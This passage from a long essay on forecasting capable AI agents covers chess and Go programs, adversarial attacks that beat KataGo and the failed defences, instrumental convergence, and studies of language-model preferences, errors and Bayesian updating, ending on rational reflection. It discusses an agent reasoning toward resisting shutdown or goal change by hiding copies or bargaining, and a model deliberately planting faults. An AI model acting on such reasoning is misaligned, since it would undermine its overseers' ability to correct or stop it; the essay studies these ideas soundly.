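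Another commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that the same calculation works well for a simple pinball machine. If we know how likely the ball is to go left or right at each junction, we can calculate where it will probably end up without assigning it a goal. For Kasparov, a weaker player's list of probabilities isn't enough, and it helps a great deal to know that he is trying to win.

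RandomBlue will sometimes blunder even if the forecaster gives obvious blunders very little probability, because small probabilities add up. If she gives blunders a total of 1% on each turn, RandomBlue will make at least one in about a third of 40-move games. She can't set that 1% to zero, because some of Deep Blue's best moves look like blunders to her. A stronger forecaster would produce a stronger RandomBlue, but it would match Deep Blue only if she could see everything that Deep Blue sees.

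She should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which program made it. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought was bad, she has probably missed something and should become more confident that it will win, whereas if RandomBlue makes it, the program has probably just drawn a bad move. She can't tell which explanation is right from the surprise alone, since a beginner's moves can be surprising too.

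### How often people find the program's move

A person's best guess at a strong program's move is usually the move she would play herself, so how often their moves agree roughly indicates how well she would predict the program. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared amateur players' moves with those of two families of programs, Stockfish and Leela. Strong versions of Leela matched the human moves at most 46% of the time. A forecaster with an independent 46% chance of predicting each move would have about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of predicting 40 in a row. Masters presumably do better than amateurs, but even at 90% per move, a forecaster would get all 40 right only 1.5% of the time.

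One version of Leela matched 40% of human moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. If these ratings follow the Elo formula, the 800-point gap gives a 1900 player an expected score of 0.99 against an 1100 player. We can therefore learn very little from the raw match rate about who will win. Stronger players may reach harder positions, and the moves on which they differ from the program may do them less harm.

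Kenneth Regan's system, which the international chess federation FIDE uses to detect cheating, corrects for the difficulty of the positions. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) explains that the system uses the gaps between a chess program's evaluations of the best moves to estimate the probability r that a player of a given skill will choose the program's top-ranked move. Two numbers fitted to millions of games, sensitivity and consistency, represent the player's skill. The number of times the player chooses the program's top-ranked move has an expected value equal to the sum of the r values and a variance equal to the sum of r(1 − r).

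Suppose that a player faces 40 positions where one move is almost forced and the probability of matching the program's move is r = 0.95, and 60 open positions where r = 0.30. The expected number of matches is 38 + 18 = 56, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. If the player matches the program 72 times, that is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, and the system would flag the games as suspicious. The same method can estimate a player's rating from the quality of the moves, without using the results of the games.

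This kind of test works only because honest players often fail to find the program's move, so officials who use it are relying on something close to Vinge's principle. But the mismatch doesn't by itself show which side is stronger, because a stronger player may also fail to predict a weaker one. Leela's choices are just as poor a guide to what amateurs will play, and the Maia programs had to be trained specifically to predict human moves at different levels.

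### When the moves are predictable

Vinge's principle doesn't apply to games that people can play perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player. They can also list every move the perfect player might make, although they may not know which of several equally good squares it will choose. Computer scientists have solved checkers and shown that perfect play leads to a draw, but nobody can memorize the whole solution. A person can therefore predict the result of a game between two perfect checkers players, but not their moves.

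Some of a superhuman chess program's moves are easy to predict. If its king is in check and it has only one legal reply, it must play that move. If an opponent captures its queen, it will usually recapture when it can.

The most important exception is running the program. A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle objected that we could predict every move by doing all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Arbital's statement of the argument does say "without machine aid", which doesn't rule out pencil and paper, but the calculations would take too long. If a program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes, a person who took ten seconds over each would need about 5,700 years to predict one move. With a copy of the program and a similar computer, she could predict the move in three minutes. This is exact simulation, as long as her copy has the same settings and no random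 differences in timing affect the search.

The same reader wondered whether Deep Blue is better at chess than we are, or only faster. Vinge similarly distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running at high speed, from strong superhumanity, which is something more. He asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran for a thousand years. Someone who carries out a program's steps by hand can get the right move without seeing why it is good, so a person can simulate a player without having its understanding.

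Cognitive uncontainability is Arbital's broader term for the case where a person can't think of all the strategies an agent might use. In the strong form, the person wouldn't recognise a strategy as a winning one even if she saw it in advance. Someone from the eleventh century couldn't tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it could cool a house, because he wouldn't know the physics. A chess program has no such hidden facts to use, since both players know the rules, so a grandmaster who sees its move and the analysis behind it may come to understand the move.

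Some evidence suggests that grandmasters can learn to do this more generally. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, and looked for concepts that seemed to go beyond human knowledge. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that exemplified these concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions.

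So people can learn part of what separates them from AlphaZero. But this result covers only four players and a selected set of positions, and it doesn't show that they could predict AlphaZero throughout a game. Suppose that such training raised a grandmaster's chance of predicting each move from 50% to 60%. A correct forecast of 40 consecutive moves would become more than a thousand times as likely, but its probability would still be only about one in a billion.

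### How KataGo lost

A forecaster can be badly wrong about the result of a game as well as the moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and KataGo lost to it.

Go programs of this kind usually learn by playing against themselves. The attacker instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. To save computation, it left out the search that KataGo would do before moving, so its simulation of the superhuman player was only approximate. The attacker had no direct access to the network's weights, but it could give the network any position and see the output.

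The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

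A Go program's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of search steps it takes before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, yet the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. When KataGo used ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

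The attacker loses to human amateurs, so no set of Elo ratings can describe the results. A 97.3% score against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above it. KataGo would also have to be far above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

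An essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared spotting mistakes by the earlier program AlphaGo to seeing exploitable patterns in stock prices with the naked eye. It advised readers to suspect very strongly at first that anyone who claims to do this is mistaken. That is reasonable advice for a spectator who merely dislikes one of the program's moves. But someone who said that KataGo's ring was about to be captured would have been right, and could have overcome the suspicion by winning game after game.

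### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won much less often, and won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version using 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different form of the attack and won 47% of 400 games against this version at 4,096 visits.

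Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had continued into 2024. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was causing the problem. New attackers beat all of them:

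| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates come from several different attackers. The one that won 91% of its games used a new trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, while the others used versions of the ring attack. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defences made some attacks harder. They also worked well against attacks the program had already played against. But training a successful attacker often took only a small fraction of the computation used to train the program it beat, and changes to the ring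 that make little difference to a human were enough to get past the defences.

The network design is not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes. A program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds these positions, so it can keep misjudging them. The researchers suggest training against more varied attacks, or using methods that have worked in poker and Stratego, but the 2024 experiments did not test whether these would solve the problem in Go.

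### Superhuman on average and ideal

KataGo's strength against people is measured by its average results, but a perfect Go player would score at least 50% against every opponent if the two played each colour equally often. A program's exploitability is the highest score any opponent can get against it, minus the highest score any opponent can get against perfect play. If the colours were evenly divided in the 1,000 games, KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points.

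Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so no one can compute perfect play, and Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses. Surprisingly, they were able to find a large one using only 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

An ideal Bayesian agent that only wanted to win would never turn a winning position into a losing one like this, unless its prior made it certain that the opponent would later make a mistake that restored the win. A forecaster can't assume the same of KataGo just because it beats every professional.

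In an essay on predicting AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the idea that knowing a system's goal saves us from predicting its behaviour. Someone who says that AlphaGo's next move will bring it closer to winning is already predicting its behaviour. KataGo's play against the ring attack supports their objection. Its developers trained it to win, and its search favoured moves with a high estimated chance of winning, but some of its estimates were wrong, and many of the moves it favoured brought it closer to losing.

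The forecaster therefore has to ask who the opponent is. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against people who know the attack. If one opponent in 50 knows it, KataGo will still win about 97% of its games against opponents chosen at random. But if the opponent has offered to bet a large sum on beating KataGo, that record is a poor guide to the result, because such an opponent is more likely to know the attack.

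## Forecasting trained AI systems from the model of an ideal agent

Forecasters have no record of results for AI systems far more capable than today's, as they had for KataGo, so some researchers have reasoned from the ideal agent instead. They expect capable systems to end up acting much like agents that maximise expected utility, and they argue that nearly any such agent would protect itself and its goals and gather resources.

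### Instrumental convergence

In *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions and act roughly as economic theory recommends. Almost all of them would then protect these functions from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

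Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues for the sake of another goal. According to the thesis, a few instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom thought that almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence. For example, a superintelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. We could still forecast something about a superintelligent agent if we knew what its designers wanted and trusted their competence, or if it were a copy of a human mind. The convergence thesis is useful when we know almost nothing about what the agent wants.

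Suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips exist in a year's time. It expects a million if it keeps running and 10,000 if someone switches it off. Any sure way of preventing the shutdown is worth taking if it reduces the total by fewer than 990,000 paperclips. The same calculation applies to an agent that wants stamps. A similar one applies if someone plans to change the paperclip agent's goal to, say, stamps, because the agent judges the plan by its current goal and would make few paperclips after the change.

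Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might give itself a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify the change so that they will make deals with it. A program that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy. The argument that an agent will try to survive also applies only if its goal extends into the future, so an agent that only wants to finish a calculation by midnight has no reason to care whether it is running tomorrow.

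The thesis describes such agents in general terms without predicting any particular act. The paperclip agent might hide a copy of itself, bargain with its owners or make itself too useful to switch off, and a less capable forecaster need not know which. This resembles Vingean uncertainty about a chess program, except that the forecaster doesn't know the agent's goal either, so she can't predict the final outcome.

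It is also a claim about "many" agents, and we need a prior over goals to turn that into a probability. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow poses the problem with a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. Suppose Sia can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among nine others. If every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally likely, there is a 90% chance that Sia's favourite is among the nine and that it stays on. But if we group the nine into three broader outcomes, the same assumption gives 75%. Developers also don't choose goals at random, and they might train a system to accept being switched off.

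### Does any behaviour maximise utility?

The thesis applies to future AI systems only if they will resemble expected-utility maximisers. The usual reasons for expecting this are coherence arguments, such as the Dutch book argument and the argument against circular preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, three swaps leave her with her original drink and three pennies poorer. According to this argument, a capable system would stop making such losing trades.

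In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. A lamp that flickers at random maximises utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to the sequence of flickers it actually produces and 0 to all others. The woman who keeps swapping drinks is coherent too, if she enjoys the swapping. Since the lamp doesn't seek money or power, we can't infer from coherence alone that a system will seek them.

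The LessWrong post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace also argues against Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts (2021), which published her reply, summarised it as the claim that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they permit.

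This reply works if we add two premises that don't follow from coherence. The first is that the system's goals concern outcomes in the world, such as how much money there is, and not the exact history of its own movements. Someone who cares only about drinks and money loses by going in circles. The second is that systems compete for customers, who will tend to choose a system that doesn't waste money in this way over one that does.

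Both premises are plausible for commercial AI, since developers often train systems on results. But an argument that relies on them is a forecast about training and markets, not just a piece of mathematics. Competition removes only the mistakes that lead to worse results in training or use, and KataGo probably kept its weakness because it seldom led to a loss in games against itself. Training on results also need not produce goals that extend beyond the task. For example, a system whose only goal is to get the current diagnosis right gains nothing from still running next year.

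### What an observer can infer from behaviour

Suppose both premises hold and we even know what the system is trying to maximise. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well someone who has watched the system in one setting could predict its decisions in another.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the system acts as though it had a world model. This is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value from other variables and unobserved background factors. From such a model we can calculate what would probably happen if someone intervened to set a variable's value. They also assume that the system always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, and that it is "grounded", which means that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision under the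 training conditions. They use the system's "beliefs" to mean probabilities derived from this model, and they make no claim about what physically happens inside the machine.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Their equations imply these results for every 100 patients on each treatment:

| Blood pressure and result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
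|---|---|---|
| Good, recovers | 20 | 40 |
| Good, does not recover | 20 | 0 |
| Poor, recovers | 20 | 20 |
| Poor, does not recover | 40 | 40 |

B is better overall, with 60 recoveries to 40. Now a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The table shows what happens to the 40 patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway. It doesn't cover the other 60, because nobody has seen how they respond once a drug has corrected their blood pressure. The AI's model could have anywhere from none to all of those 60 recovering on a given treatment, so the AI may expect 20 to 80 recoveries on A and 40 to 100 on B. Bellot and colleagues write out two complete models that reproduce the table. In one, B would give 80 recoveries and A would give 20, while in the other, A would give 80 and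 B would give 40. The AI's behaviour in training fits both models equally well, so we can't say which treatment it will choose.

The smallest advantage that the AI could expect B to have over A is

P(good pressure and recovery, on B) + P(good pressure and no recovery, on A) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

The smallest advantage it could expect A to have over B is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. If either number were above zero, we could rule out the other treatment, but neither is, so we can't rule out A or B. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of test is exact: whenever it doesn't rule out a decision, some model that fits all the data would make that decision the best one.

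Prediction gets easier if the new conditions were already common in training. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients had good blood pressure, and all of these recovered on B and half on A. The AI would expect at least 90 recoveries on B and at most 55 on A, so it would certainly choose B. With these recovery rates, we can predict the choice whenever more than two thirds of the patients had good blood pressure. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, no amount of training data lets us rule out any decision.

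Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, the two minimum advantages fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The AI might instead have learned its own standard of recovery. If patients who really recover meet that standard at least 90% of the time, the minimums are −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how its standard relates to ours, both minimums fall to −1, and we learn nothing from its behaviour.

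These limits matter for instrumental convergence. If people hardly ever tried to switch a system off during training, the two probabilities in the formula are close to zero for an attempted shutdown, and the result is close to −1. The system's record is then almost no evidence of whether it would resist. Bostrom can still predict resistance because he also assumes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions, so its model should be roughly right outside training too. A forecaster who knows the truth can then work out what the agent will do. She doesn't know it in the medical case, but she does know that a system makes no paperclips while it is off. The prediction therefore depends on the system understanding shutdowns and having a goal that extends beyond one, and good results in training don't establish either.

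### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers have begun to measure how closely language models resemble the ideal agent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and counted how often each model picked each option. They then fitted the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. For example, if two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fitted probability that the model picks the first is 84%.

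If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, as with the tea, coffee and juice. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets were circular. Larger models' utility for a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, which is how an ideal agent values a gamble. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

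A consistent ranking is weaker evidence of goals than it may seem. A program that scored descriptions by how cheerful they sound would rank them without contradicting itself, but it wouldn't be trying to bring anything about. Mazeika and colleagues went beyond consistency by testing models on 20 small scenarios in which one starting situation leads to a good ending more often than another, for example 70% of the time rather than 20%. Larger models valued the starting situations more closely in line with the endings they led to. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models were drawing on some knowledge of which situations lead to which endings.

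Some of the results bear directly on Omohundro's list. Larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, as we would expect of agents that protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes. The evidence on power is less favourable to the thesis. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, but this preference didn't grow with capability, and the more capable models mostly disfavoured coercive power. In all these results the models were choosing between sentences, so their choices may reflect what developers trained them to write more than what the models would do with real opportunities.

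### Are a model's errors systematic or erratic?

An ideal agent with the wrong goal would keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether the failures of language models look like this. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a model's code passes a test in 70% of runs, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%. A model that failed every time would have an error-incoherence of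 zero.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But even on a single question, runs with more reasoning than usual were more erratic than shorter runs, though about equally accurate.

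Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it consistently. The researchers conclude that advanced systems doing hard tasks will probably fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

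This is evidence against treating the tested models as agents with one fixed wrong goal, but the measure can't distinguish random failures from deliberate ones on a single pass-or-fail test. Error-incoherence on such a test always equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 95% of the time scores 95% whether its failures are random slips or it deliberately plants a fault in one run out of twenty. Hägele and colleagues point out another limit, which is that their tasks had clear right answers. They therefore don't think training had aimed the models at the wrong target, and they worry that if it had, systematic error would come to dominate as models improved.

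Some variance is also easy to remove. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

The findings on preferences and on errors are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues pooled repeated answers before fitting utilities, so a model that chose the parrot in 70% of runs counted as having a mild preference for parrots. Hägele and colleagues measured how much single runs differ. A model can have orderly tendencies on average and still be erratic in any one run, in which case the ideal agent is a better guide to its average behavior than to its next act.

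### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compared how far a model's odds shifted after it read some evidence with the shift implied by Bayes' theorem, given the probabilities the model itself assigned to that evidence. For instance, reading that someone prefers writers who are social observers should shift the odds that their favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the expected and actual shifts was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion.

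All the tested models updated too little. The Qwen model's shifts in log odds were, on average, about 48% of the right size. An agent that updated this way after the positive disease test would multiply the odds of illness by about 4 instead of 18, and reach a probability of 4% instead of 15%.

Imran and colleagues tested only models that had at most about 15 billion parameters and had not been further trained as assistants. They also doubt whether the probability a model gives to a string of words is the belief it acts on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a way to compare candidates for a model's belief by applying the same coefficient to the probabilities the model states and to those a simple probe reads from its internal activity. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that a decision maker may sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability.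 A model's actions could therefore follow its stated beliefs even when those beliefs are incoherent.

Another test uses the fact that an ideal agent, like the doctors who compared test results, can't expect its own credence to move in a particular direction. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that language models broke this rule in controlled experiments in 2024.

Newer models can do much better if they have time to think. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of related events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and type of inconsistency. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Copies of a model in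 separate conversations can therefore give probabilities that don't fit together, even though two copies of one program seemed good candidates for sharing a prior. So it matters whether we count the model or a single conversation as the agent.

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior and all the relevant probabilities. By the end, models that answered without reasoning gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models calculated nearly exact posteriors, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout.

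In a harder version, no formula gives the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, so it reported invented results or used approximations that were too crude. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and performed about as well as the ideal agent.

These impressive results concern problems that someone has already specified. The model's task in the protein worlds is like the drug regulator's, except that the calculation is small enough to finish. Filbry and colleagues also used Twenty Questions, where the likelihoods came from the model's own judgements. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Neither test shows that a model keeps and uses such credences when nobody has asked for them.

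### How far the results reach

A forecaster can reasonably expect a recent model that uses reasoning and code to come close to the ideal posterior in a small, well-specified problem. She can also use a model's ranking of outcomes to predict its typical choice in a short question, though with many exceptions. She has much less reason to expect such a model to pursue one wrong goal consistently through a long, difficult task.

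Trends with model size are harder to use for forecasting. Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in larger models, while Hägele and colleagues found less on some hard tasks. But a task that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor, and on easy questions errors became more consistent as models grew. If that continues, a future system could be erratic only on tasks that present models can't attempt. So the forecast depends on whether we care about a fixed task, such as running a company's accounts, or about tasks at the limit of the system's abilities.

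None of these results refutes instrumental convergence, because the thesis is about agents with lasting goals, and the tests don't establish that any of the models has such goals. A model's coherent answers about parrots and paintings don't confirm the thesis either. The most useful evidence would come from systems trained to pursue results over months, in trials where people try to switch them off or change their goals. An ordinary training record doesn't include these conditions, so observing the system in them would narrow the range of world models that fit its behaviour.

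## Deferring to the ideal agent when your own evidence is unclear: the unmarked clock

Anyone who forecasts an AI system has to guess at its beliefs from outside. But people can also be unsure what their own evidence is, and therefore what an ideal agent would believe given that evidence. The drug regulator knew exactly which signal she had received but couldn't do the calculation. In the case below, the calculation takes a few seconds, but the person doesn't know one of its inputs.

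### A glance at the clock

In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Timothy Williamson (2013) imagines a clock with a single hand and no marks on its dial. In a simplified version, the hand jumps between 60 positions, one for each minute. Chloe glances at it from a few feet away. She can see roughly where the hand points but can't tell neighbouring minutes apart.

Suppose her eyesight is good to within a minute. If the hand is at 20, her glance rules out everything except 19, 20 and 21. If it is at 21, her glance leaves 20, 21 and 22. She started with equal credence in all 60 positions, so her evidence now supports a credence of one third in each remaining position.

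Chloe can't tell exactly which positions her glance has ruled out. If she knew that it had left only 19, 20 and 21, and knew how good her eyesight was, she could infer that the hand was at 20, since only that position leaves those three. But nobody can read the exact minute from such a glance. So she has higher-order uncertainty, meaning she is unsure which credences her evidence supports.

Williamson uses the clock to argue that people can know something without knowing that they know it. When the hand is at 20, Chloe knows that it is somewhere from 19 to 21. She wouldn't know this if the hand were anywhere else (at 19, for instance, she couldn't rule out 18). On her evidence, there is a one-third chance that the hand is at 20, and so a one-third chance that she knows this. If the dial had many more positions and her margin of error were 50 positions either way, the chance would be 1 in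 101. She would then know where the hand was to within 50 positions, even though her evidence made it almost certain that she didn't.

### Rational Reflection

If Chloe could find out what an ideal agent with her evidence would believe, it seems obvious that she should believe the same. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, states this as a principle:

Cr(A | the ideal credence in A is x) = x

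Here Cr is the person's own credence, and the ideal credence is the most rational one for someone in her situation. In Christensen's example, a bettor studies a lot of data and arrives at a 40% credence that a horse called Mr. Ed will finish in the money. An infallible "Epistemology Oracle" then tells him that his data support 70%. He should clearly move to 70%, or very close to it. If the Oracle says only that the right figure is between 60% and 80%, he should move into that range.

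The principle also fits ordinary self-doubt. Ava and Brayden both have 70% credence that the next US president will be a Democrat. Ava thinks she may have misjudged the evidence slightly in either direction, so she can reasonably stay at 70%. Brayden, a Republican, learns that he nearly always overestimates the chance of things he dislikes, so he should lower his credence.

A pilot has just calculated that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airstrip when she sees that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet. At that height, a lack of oxygen can impair her judgement without her noticing. The altimeter reading has no direct bearing on the fuel, but it should make her less confident in her calculation. Suppose she was 98% sure, and now thinks it equally likely that the ideal credence is 98% or 50%. Under the principle, she should average the two, which gives 74%.

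### How the principle fails

Let A be the claim that Chloe's clock hand is at an odd minute.

| Hand at | Positions left by the glance | Ideal credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 1/3 |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 2/3 |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 1/3 |

The pattern continues around the dial, so the ideal credence in A is 2/3 whenever A is false and 1/3 whenever A is true. Chloe can work this out before she looks. If someone then tells her that the ideal credence in A is 2/3, she can infer that the hand is at an even minute, so her credence in A should be 0. If she learns instead that the ideal credence is 1/3, her credence should be 1. Under Rational Reflection, however, her credence should match the ideal credence in both cases.

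The principle also gives the wrong answer if nobody tells her anything. With the hand at 20, her evidence supports a credence of one third in each row of the table. Averaging the ideal credences gives

(1/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 4/9,

but the ideal credence in her situation is 2/3.

The problem also arises when the credences aren't equal thirds. In Christensen's main version, the hand is at 21 and Chloe should have 30% credence in 21, 20% in each neighbour and 10% in the minutes beyond those. Her credence in 21 should be 30% only if the hand is there, and lower otherwise. From her perspective, then, 30% is probably too high and certainly not too low, and her estimate of the ideal credence is just under 20%. Her position looks like Brayden's, but if she lowers her credence, she moves away from what her evidence supports.

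Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, shows that the conflict doesn't depend on clocks. Let P′ be any set of credences that Chloe thinks might be ideal, and apply Rational Reflection to the claim "P′ is ideal". Her credence in this claim, given that P′ is ideal, must be 1, because any claim has a credence of 1 given itself. Rational Reflection then requires P′ to assign the claim a credence of 1 too. The same is true of every other candidate, so each must assign a credence of 1 to the claim that it is the ideal one. Rational Reflection therefore works only for somebody who is sure that an ideal agent in her position would have no higher-order uncertainty.

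### What the ideal agent would think if it knew it was ideal

Elga compares the candidates to a panel of supposed experts, one of whom is the true expert. Suppose Sherlock is the true expert but isn't sure of it. If you assume that he is, you are using information that he lacks, so you shouldn't simply copy his opinions. You should ask what he would think if he had this information too. Elga calls the resulting principle New Rational Reflection:

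Cr(A | P′ is ideal) = P′(A | P′ is ideal)

Let P19, P20 and P21 be the ideal credences when the hand is at 19, 20 and 21. P20 gives A a credence of 2/3. But "P20 is ideal" is true only if the hand is at 20, so once we add that information, P20's credence in A falls to 0. By the same reasoning, P19's and P21's rise to 1. With the hand at 20, Chloe gives each candidate one third, and her credence in A should be

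(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1) = 2/3,

which is the ideal credence.

The new principle still rules out some kinds of overconfidence. Elga's Pangloss is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed, although he thinks this figure is probably too high and certainly not too low. Suppose he thinks the ideal credence is equally likely to be 99% or 66%. To be 99% confident overall, he must be about 99% confident even assuming that 66% is ideal. This is unreasonable because 66% being ideal gives him no extra reason to expect success, whereas in Chloe's case the ideal credence is itself evidence about where the hand is.

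New Rational Reflection takes more information to use than the old principle. The bettor needed only one number from the Oracle, but now you have to know what the ideal agent thinks about its own credences and how its opinions would change if it learned that those credences were ideal. In the clock case, this also makes the advice almost uninformative. "P20 is ideal" just means that the hand is at 20, so the principle implies that if the hand is at 20, Chloe should believe that it isn't at an odd minute, which she could have worked out without an ideal agent.

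### Trusting the ideal agent with a decision

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that New Rational Reflection is too weak. In its example, either a or b is true, and the supposed expert always gives 80% to the false one. Someone who starts at 50% can defer to this expert and still satisfy the principle, even though nobody should let this expert place bets for them. This is because the principle concerns only the opinions the expert would have after learning which of its possible opinions was the ideal one, and learning that would tell it whether a or b is true.

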